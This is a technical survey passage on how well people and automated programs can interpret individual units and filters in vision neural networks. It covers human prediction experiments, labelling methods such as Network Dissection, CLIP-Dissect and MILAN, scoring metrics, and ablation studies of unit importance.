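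The harder test could be unfair if, for example, a unit responds very strongly to cats and moderately to cars. The reference photographs would all show cats, which would not help a participant choose a photograph of a car. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that the distribution of such a unit's activations might have separate peaks. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, so they expected the harder photographs to activate the units for much the same reasons as the reference images.

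This evidence is only partial, because two causes can produce a single peak. If cats give activations from 4 to 10 and cars from 2 to 7, the ranges overlap and may form one peak. Less extreme test photographs also have more similar activations, which makes the choice harder even for someone who understands the unit. But Cammarata and colleagues studied a curve detector that responded to curves at both high and low activations, so strong and weak responses can have much the same cause.

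The doubt about fairness bears more on why people failed than on how much their failure matters in practice. A hospital's ordinary scans will rarely activate a unit as strongly as its top-activating images do. If the unit also responds moderately to something else, a user who relies on those images will be misled. Showing people images from the whole range of activations, as Cammarata and colleagues did, is an obvious remedy.

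### Testing directions instead of units

These experiments rest on the assumption that single units are the right things to test. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared units with directions in the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used CRAFT, the matrix factorisation method, to divide the layer's activations into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest in those photographs. People then chose between two photographs as before, with references for either the unit or the direction.

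In three experiments with 481 people, participants consistently found directions easier to interpret than units, especially in deeper layers. The team also changed the procedure to make it harder to answer by elimination. ResNet-50's directions were spread across more units than VGG16's, and ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG16 only when people judged directions. A comparison based on single units could therefore miss an improvement in a newer network.

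The study by Colin and colleagues is the best human evidence in favour of combinations of filters, or directions, but its comparison gives them an advantage. The method looks for a pattern that many of a unit's top photographs share, so the photographs that activate the resulting direction are likely to look alike. The study required the directions to affect the network's answers, so they are more than a convenient way to sort photographs, but this doesn't show that later layers treat each one as a separate feature.

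### Replacing people with a similarity model

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaced the participants with a program that chooses the test photograph most similar to any of the references. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) developed this idea into a score and checked it against human results.

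They used DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of images as people do. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of reference images, and $s$ the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

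The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and a larger $\alpha$ moves that probability closer to 0 or 1. If $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.4 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has similarities of 0.45 and 0.5, the sum in brackets is 0.25. With $\alpha = 10$, the probability is 0.92. A unit's score is the average over 20 such trials.

The scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 for single units. Because each unit's human score came from only about 30 answers, even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82. The correlation was 0.98 for the averages of whole networks. The team also used the score to predict which untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 would be easiest and hardest. In a new experiment, 236 people found the units predicted to be easy easier than random units, and those predicted to be hard harder.

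The automated score allowed a comparison of more than 70 million units across 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet scored highest, but model averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. More accurate models tended to score lower (a correlation of about -0.5). The most readable units scored similarly across models, and most of the difference came from the least readable ones. In some models, a large group of units scored little better than chance.

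In a ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, the average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass and then fell as accuracy improved. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Wider layers tended to score higher, which fits the idea that extra units reduce superposition, although the team warns that other differences between layers could explain the higher scores.

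The score has the same weaknesses as the task it imitates. Suppose that $q^+$ is equally similar to both sets of references, while $q^-$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the weak references and 0.4 to the strong ones. The sum is then 0.2 and the probability is 0.88, even though nothing in the images indicates what the unit detects. Even an untrained network scores above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour, so a high score doesn't show that training produced a useful detector.

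Zimmermann and colleagues also found no systematic difference between a model's own units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Colin and colleagues' 2024 experiments favoured directions over units, but used matrix factorisation and human participants. Whether dictionaries help may therefore depend on how researchers make and test them.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses other automated measures to estimate how clearly a set of images shares a theme and whether the images have several unrelated themes. User studies compared these estimates with people's judgements.

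### Ratings of synthesised images

Newer synthesised images might help people more than those from the 2017 method. Görgün and colleagues tested their VITAL images with 58 people in three tasks.

- They read the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well a synthesised image showed it.
- They looked at photographic patches that strongly activate a unit inside the network and rated how well a synthesised image matched them.
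- They described a synthesised image of a class in their own words. A language model then measured how close the description was to the class name.

VITAL did best on all three tasks. On the two rating tasks, it received roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. On the third, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than theirs. VITAL also came first in a separate study where people chose among options instead of giving ratings.

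The ratings show that people can recognise the intended subject, but not that they can predict the unit's response. As Görgün and colleagues acknowledge, people see the class name in the first task, so they know what to look for. The second task has a more serious problem, because VITAL makes its images from such patches, so the two should match.

The free descriptions are better evidence, since participants had no name or photograph to guide them. However, they concern whole classes, whose meaning researchers already know, rather than units inside the network. None of the three tasks compares people who have seen VITAL's images with people who have seen only photographs. Borowski and colleagues made that comparison for the older method and found that people did better with photographs.

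### Whether larger models are becoming easier to read

The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people can't solve by elimination. Participants saw a synthesised image, nine top-activating photographs and heat maps showing where a feature was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Other participants described features in words.

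The click score compares the heat map's value at the clicked point with its values elsewhere in the photograph. A click on a point of average value scores 50, and a click on the highest point scores 100. For example, if the average value is higher than the values in 70% of the photograph, a click on a point whose value is higher than those in 85% of it scores 75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100.

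The team tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people across the two tasks. A transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 86, while four newer models of similar size, trained on much larger collections, scored between 71 and 80. Scores did not correlate significantly with ImageNet accuracy, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

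Models whose features were active in small, compact regions scored higher. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found no such reliable relationship among single units, so the relationship may hold only for differences between models or for autoencoder features. Confidence was a poor guide to the score, since in the description task people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest click score.

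By contrast, Dravid and colleagues found that the units different models share become more selective as the models grow. To measure this in vision models, they used GPT-5.4, a language model that can also analyse images, to judge whether the 20 images that most activated each unit had a single visual feature in common. In larger vision models, GPT-5.4 identified a common feature more often for shared units and less often for the rest.

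This is compatible with the 2023 result, which was an average over randomly chosen units. Suppose that 20% of a small model's units are shared, and that 60% of the shared units and 40% of the others are readable. Overall, 44% of its units are readable. A model with ten times as many units would have only about 8% shared units, if the number of shared units grows as Dravid and colleagues measured. Even if 90% of those were readable, the overall figure would fall to 39% if readability among the rest dropped slightly, to 35%.

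The two studies also measured different things. Dravid and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether a unit's top-activating images share a theme, and did not test whether people can predict the unit's response. Some of the models they studied were also far larger than any in the 2023 study. Testing people separately on shared and unshared units, with photographs from across each unit's range of responses, would show whether the shared units are also easier to predict.

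## Whether a short description can capture a filter

In the prediction experiments, people studied images and never had to describe what a unit responds to. Written descriptions would be more convenient for a hospital with 22,720 inherited filters, because staff could search them for anything that looks out of place. Several programs now write such descriptions automatically, but establishing how much of a unit's behaviour the descriptions capture is harder.

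### Matching a unit with labelled pixels

Network Dissection, the method used in the rotation experiment, compares each unit with a fixed list of concepts. The list comes from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image collections. Its concepts include objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and whole scenes. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for one on a black cat's leg.

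The program handles each unit in five steps.

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and collects the unit's activations at all positions.
2. It sets a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the labelled image and fills the gaps by interpolation. Halfway between activations of 2 and 6, the enlarged map has a 4.
4. It marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
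5. It compares the marked pixels with the pixels labelled with each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels marked for unit $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set labelled with concept $c$. The unit takes the name of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

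Suppose a unit marks 5,000 pixels across the dataset, 8,000 pixels show grass, and 2,000 are in both sets. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 - 2,000 = 11,000 pixels, so the score is 2,000 / 11,000 = 0.18 and the unit counts as a grass detector. If only 500 pixels overlapped, the score would be 500 / 12,500 = 0.04, exactly at the cut-off. A unit can therefore qualify when nearly 90% of the pixels it marks show something other than grass. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked.

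But a low score doesn't always mean a poor match. If grass covered 5% of all pixels and a unit marked 0.5% of all pixels, every one of them on grass, the score would be 0.1.

Bau and colleagues checked the names by showing online workers the 15 image regions that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and asking whether a phrase described most of them. A unit counted as interpretable if the workers agreed with the description a person had written for it in Zhou and colleagues' 2014 study. A second group of workers then judged the human descriptions of the interpretable units again.

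| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only the interpretable units, so workers accepted the program's names for about 138 units in the fifth layer (54% of the layer) and about 21 units in the first (22%). Broden has few concepts for the simple patterns that early layers detect, and the program can't correctly name a unit whose pattern is missing from Broden. It named one unit in the fourth layer "crosswalk", where a person had written "horizontal lines".

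Filters can also be described with the classes that the network was trained to recognise, which requires no pixel labels. In *Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, Nguyen, Hagenmayer and colleagues tagged each filter of the ImageNet network VGG16 with the classes that activate it most on average. One filter received the tags "table lamp", "yurt" and "lampshade", which are all shaped like trapezoids. When the team reviewed 100 filters, the tags had something in common in 88% of cases. But the reader still has to work out what the tags share, and class names can't describe parts such as ears or wings.

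### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Some units respond to a group of things that Broden lists separately. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to describe units with concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. Their 1,105 concepts form more than 200 million groups of three, so the program can't try every formula. It keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats.

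In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, Network Dissection labelled one unit a "bullring" detector, with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised this to 0.17. The formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields, so the unit seems to detect most kinds of sports field. Across the last convolutional layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was expected, because a search that allows long formulas also includes the short ones.

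Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Some formulas looked like a random list but described a single pattern that Broden doesn't include. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for instance, was the formula for a unit that detects vertical rails. Cammarata similarly explained the unit for cats and cars by a shape that both share.

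Later work improved the search, although trying every formula is still infeasible in most settings (*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, 2025). *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) saves time by estimating each formula's score and calculating it exactly only if the formula could still be among the best. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) finds separate formulas for different ranges of activation, so weak activations are described too. The original method also depends on images with labelled regions (*CoSy*, 2024), which few specialist collections have.

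### Free text and image-text models

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes captions for units. Its developers took 20,000 units from seven networks and showed people the 15 images that most activated each one, with the active regions highlighted. For each unit, three people described what the highlighted regions had in common, which produced 60,000 descriptions.

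MILAN learned from these how likely a person is to give description $d$ for a set of regions $E$, and how likely the same description is for any unit. It chooses the description with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

Subtracting the second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose people would write "animals" for 10% of sets like this one and 5% of units in general, and "grass near animals" for 6% of such sets and 0.1% of units in general. The values are then -1.70 for "animals" and -1.43 for "grass near animals". MILAN therefore chooses the longer description, even though people would give it less often.

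For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection scored 0.24 on an automatic measure of agreement with human descriptions. MILAN's serious mistakes included describing brass instruments as noodle dishes and leaving cupcakes out of its description of a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

Describe-and-Dissect uses general-purpose models instead of training its own. One model describes cropped regions from the top images, a language model summarises the descriptions, and an image generator makes images from the summary. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) suspect in *LINE* that the cropped fragments can mislead the first model and lead to vague descriptions such as "various perched creatures".

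Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided both labelled regions and human descriptions by using CLIP.

1. CLIP scores how well every image in a collection matches every word on a list.
2. The program records the unit's average activation for each image.
3. It chooses the word whose scores best match the activations, giving most weight to images that strongly activate the unit.

CLIP-Dissect can use any images and any words the user chooses. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words, and the program named all the units in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. They tested its accuracy on the final layer of a scene network, where each unit's correct name is the name of its class. The test covered the 267 classes that Broden includes, and both CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection chose from Broden's concepts. CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name for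 58% of these units, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. In a separate evaluation of 500 randomly chosen units, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match for 65.5%.

### Describing weaker responses

Most of these programs look only at a unit's strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out. They switched off ResNet-50's units one at a time and recorded the combined change in accuracy and error for each image. The table shows how much of a unit's total effect came from the images that activate it most.

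| Images included, out of 50,000 | Average share of the unit's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

MILAN uses only a unit's top 15 images. Each accounts for almost nine times as much of the unit's effect as an average image, but there are so few of them that more than 99% of the effect occurs on other images.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore described a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation for image $x$ is

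$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows concept $c_i$, and $w_i$ is the concept's weight. The probabilities come from image labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The program fits the weights to activations from the whole range, then builds a short description by adding one concept at a time. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another would hardly improve the prediction.

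Suppose a description contains 2.6 × ski and 2.0 × sled. An image that shows a ski with probability 0.9 and a sled with probability 0.1 then has a predicted activation of 2.34 + 0.20 = 2.54. One real unit in ResNet-50 responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, and someone looking only at its top images would have missed the weaker response.

### Programs that run their own experiments

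Descriptions based on existing photographs can confuse things that occur together, such as cows and grass. MAIA, a language model agent that can use other programs, runs experiments to separate them. It can inspect the images that activate a unit most, generate new images and edit existing ones. For example, it could remove the grass from a photograph of a cow to test whether the unit's activation falls.

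Describing units with MAIA is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid about $65 for descriptions of 100 ResNet-50 units, including second attempts for about ten units that had received no description. At the same rate, describing all 22,720 units would cost almost $15,000.

The agent in *AnyBottle* (2026) also runs experiments before naming a unit, and it is instructed to join distinct concepts with "OR". When it runs on a local model, the images don't fit into the prompt, so the agent works from a written summary of the top four images. It may therefore never test a detail that the summary omits.

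LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that score highly for the unit and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model generates a new concept based on the scores so far, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also generates a broader concept that summarises the best ones, and LINE selects the highest-scoring concept as the unit's name. For one unit, the concepts progressed from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting". On average, the selected name came from the language model for 25% of units.

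Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, object that such programs name every unit, even units that may have no clear function. Their program SIEVE skips a unit if its strongest activations are not much higher than its typical ones. For each remaining unit, it groups the top images by similarity, uses CLIP to find candidate names for each group, and tests each name on newly generated pictures. For one unit in ResNet-18, the candidates were "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The unit responded to 26% of the beard pictures and 98% of the coat pictures, so SIEVE kept only the second name.

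About 86% of the pictures generated from SIEVE's descriptions of ResNet-50 units activated the intended unit, compared with 45-58% for earlier methods. The comparison favours SIEVE because it discards descriptions that fail this test and the other methods don't. Generated pictures also can't show what else activates a unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues add that image generators and language models may handle specialist subjects such as medical scans poorly, so these methods may not work on a hospital's own images.

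### What a good score should reward

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed with a small example that the choice of score can decide which description wins. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds only to the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". If $A$ is the set of images that activate the unit and $C$ the set that fit the description, then

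$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The description "animal" has perfect recall because all three activating images show animals, even though the bear, the monkey and the flamingo don't activate the unit. "Dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates the unit, even though the cat does too. IoU is the only one of the three metrics on which "pet" scores higher than every other description.

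Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any score. Both start with a correct description and a list of the images that fit it. The missing-labels test removes about half of the images from the list at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds random images until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a description that is too general. A good score should fall in both tests. The table shows how often each score fell in experiments on vision and language models.

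| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 99.99% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% |

Inverse AUC, which other papers often call AUC, measures how well a unit's activations separate images that fit the description from those that don't. Only five of the 18 scores passed both the experimental and theoretical versions of the two tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds). Passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a score is reliable.

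Most failures occurred because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active for 10 of 10,000 images and the description fits exactly those 10. If the description also fit 10 other images, accuracy would fall only from 100% to 99.9%, because the description would still be right about 9,990 images, but IoU would fall from 1 to 0.5.

These results weaken some of the earlier evidence. The workers who checked Network Dissection's names saw only top-activating regions, so their check measured recall, and they could have accepted "animal" for the pets unit. SIEVE's test measures something close to precision, and "dog" would score very well on it. Any test that generates pictures from a description has this bias, because it produces no examples of what the description leaves out.

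The bias also affects *CoSy*, a benchmark that generates images from each description and scores the description by AUC and mean activation difference. LINE's descriptions had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither score passes both tests, and that LINE and the benchmark use the same image generator. They therefore also measured the correlation between each unit's activations on real images and SIGLIP's estimate of how well those images fit the description. LINE still came first overall, but its average correlation was only 0.047. A description can score almost perfectly on the benchmark and still reveal very little about how the unit responds to ordinary images.

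### How much the descriptions leave out

Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether images fit a unit's description, then correlated the answers with the unit's activations over the whole dataset. Earlier studies had mostly shown people only the images that activated a unit most. They tested descriptions from five programs on 100 random units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer.

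Having three people check all 50,000 images for a single description would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but may contain no examples of a rare concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used SigLIP's estimates and the unit's activations to sample more of the images likely to affect the correlation most. They corrected for the uneven sampling by weighting the images, so one that was 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counted one fiftieth as much.

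Workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a great deal when concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two workers both report seeing it, the probability that it is there is

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

If SigLIP had already put the probability at 50%, the same two answers would raise it to 98%. Combining people's answers with SigLIP's estimates reduced the number of answers needed about fivefold, and the sampling method reduced it about thirtyfold. Together they cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

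The table shows the average correlations. Each description, including those from Linear Explanations, contained a single concept or phrase. For each unit, INVERT chooses the class whose images the unit's activations best separate from all others.

| Method | ResNet-50, people's answers | ResNet-50, with SigLIP's estimates | Average for both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
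| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line prediction can explain, so even the best average, 0.19, corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. This figure somewhat understates what the descriptions capture, because workers made mistakes and a yes-or-no answer can't reflect every difference in the strength of a unit's response, but the descriptions still leave out most of what these units do.

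Longer descriptions help if they contain suitable concepts. In an automatic comparison on ResNet-50, the version of Linear Explanations that uses image labels reached a correlation of 0.18 when it used one concept and 0.29 when it used about four on average, which raises the share of variance explained from about 3% to 9%. Formulas built from Broden's concepts reached only 0.14, or 0.15 when they used 15 concepts spread over five activation ranges. Broden probably lacks the animal species needed to describe late layers of an ImageNet network.

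Surprisingly, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did no better than simpler programs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the two focus on strong activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and that the quality of these descriptions varies more from unit to unit. Both programs might do better on sparse autoencoder features, which are more likely to have a single meaning.

Linear Explanations' lead warrants some caution because Oikarinen and Weng developed both that method and CLIP-Dissect. The winning version also uses SigLIP, which helped select the images and interpret the answers, but that version stayed ahead when the team left SigLIP's estimates out of the final calculation. The workers weren't specialists, so the study can't show which method would best describe filters that respond to signs of disease.

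### Whether another dataset would give another name

A program that compares a unit with thousands of concepts may choose one that fits well only by chance. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) calculated how far a score measured on a sample of images can differ from its true value. For accuracy, with $n$ images and $|C|$ candidate concepts, the difference is at most

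$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every concept at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 50,000 images, 1,000 concepts and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.01. For IoU, only images that activate the unit or show the concept count towards $n$. If there are 500 of these, the limit rises to about 0.10, so two concepts with scores of 0.30 and 0.35 could easily be in the wrong order. The limits are cautious, because they ignore similarities between concepts.

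Accuracy is the easiest of these scores to estimate, but it failed the tests for both missing and extra labels, so even a precise estimate of it does little to distinguish good descriptions from bad ones. In simulations where a concept appeared in one image in 1,000, IoU and precision were much more reliable than AUC and recall.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether programs give a filter the same name when the images change. They made 100 new datasets by drawing images at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and ran the program on each. Their method reports as many of the most frequent names as it takes to cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. If the names were "bird" in 70 runs, "feather" in 26 and "sky" in 4, it would report "bird" and "feather".

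On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete names than CLIP-Dissect, perhaps because it uses the location of each response. CLIP-Dissect's names varied more and included puzzling ones such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but the method sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed.

The guarantee that the reported set probably contains the right concept holds only if that concept is on the original list and scores clearly higher than the others. Yan and colleagues give the example of a unit in a chest X-ray network that seems to detect cloudy areas of the lung but responds to markings one hospital puts on its scans. If the list has no entry for the markings and they usually appear on scans of cloudy lungs, all 100 runs could give the same wrong name. Scans from a second hospital would be more likely to expose the mistake.

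## Whether networks rely on the filters that people can name

An accurate description of a filter identifies what makes it respond, but the network may make little use of that response. Researchers test how much a network relies on particular units mainly by ablation, which means switching them off. Early results suggested that units that clearly respond more to some kinds of input than to others matter no more than other units. Later experiments showed that the result depends on whether researchers measure accuracy overall or on particular classes.

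### Class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend most on the units that respond mainly to one class. For each unit, they averaged the feature map to get one number per image, then averaged those numbers over the images of each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all the other classes, the unit's class selectivity is

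$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Selectivity ranges from 0, for a unit with the same average activation for every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class. If a unit averages 6 for cats and 2 for the other classes, its selectivity is (6 - 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5.

A unit can detect something nameable without being very selective for a class. Four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are furry animals (cats, dogs, deer and horses). A perfect fur detector that averages 4 on each of these and 0 on the rest has a class selectivity of only 0.5, and a detector of vertical edges might score close to 0. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features.

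Ablating a unit meant setting its whole feature map to zero for every image and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, removing the more selective units tended to do less damage (a correlation of -0.428). Early layers accounted for nearly all of this relationship, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others. DeepMind (2018) summarised the result as showing that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

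Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that research focused on such units could be misleading.

### Losses on particular classes

All these measurements were averages over every class, which can hide a large effect on a single class. Suppose a network sorts photographs into 100 equally common classes, and someone removes a unit that detects beds.

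| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 80% | 20% |
| Each of the other 99 classes | 50% | 50.5% |
| Average | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The network now misses most bedrooms, yet its average accuracy has hardly changed, because tiny gains on the other classes nearly cancel the loss.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing one unit from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene could sharply lower accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class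 by more than 10 points when removed.

The largest change among 365 classes will often look big by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer. This generally did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing units did. They also fitted a simple classifier to three networks to predict which class removing a unit would damage most, using only how well the unit matched various labelled concepts. On two other networks, the classifier was right for 38.67% of units, compared with about 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random.

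The two studies are therefore compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the worst-affected class. A unit's close match with a nameable concept also predicted damage to a particular class, though less strongly. They suggest that nameable units contribute to many classes. A bed detector, for example, might help to recognise bedrooms, hostels and hotel rooms.

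Single units may matter less in newer networks. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 also uses, each unit carried less information about particular classes. Randomly switching off half of a layer's units during training had a stronger effect. Removing any one unit from that layer then did much less damage, and far fewer of its units matched a concept.

### Removing 20 units or the other 492

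In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scenes and removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer separately, to rank them by importance to one class. For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The team then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images without retraining it.

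| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | - |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Four units, less than 1% of the layer, accounted for more than half of the network's accuracy above chance on ski resorts (17.4 of 31.4 percentage points). Other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

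These figures show that each class depends on a small part of the layer, but Bau and colleagues chose the units by importance, not by whether anyone could name them. In a separate comparison, units important to many classes matched labelled concepts better than units important to one class or none. This gives some support to the view that single filters are readable detectors. However, objects are unusually good clues to the type of scene, so the relationship might be weaker for a task such as grading tumours.

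Bau and colleagues also examined adversarial examples. In one, an invisible change to a photograph of a ski resort made the network call it a bedroom. The change weakened the responses of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and activated units for beds, heads and sofas where there were none. Invisible changes may therefore affect the network's answer partly through units that people can name.

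### Raising and lowering selectivity during training

Ablation can show what a trained network loses without a unit, but not whether the network needed to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, investigated this by adding a term to the training error:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error and $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the network's units. Since training reduces $L$, a positive $\alpha$ makes units more selective and a negative one makes them less so.

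In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, setting $\alpha = -1$ lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Positive values of $\alpha$ raised selectivity but lowered accuracy, even at the smallest value tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy was only about 25%. On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to about a twentieth of the usual level.

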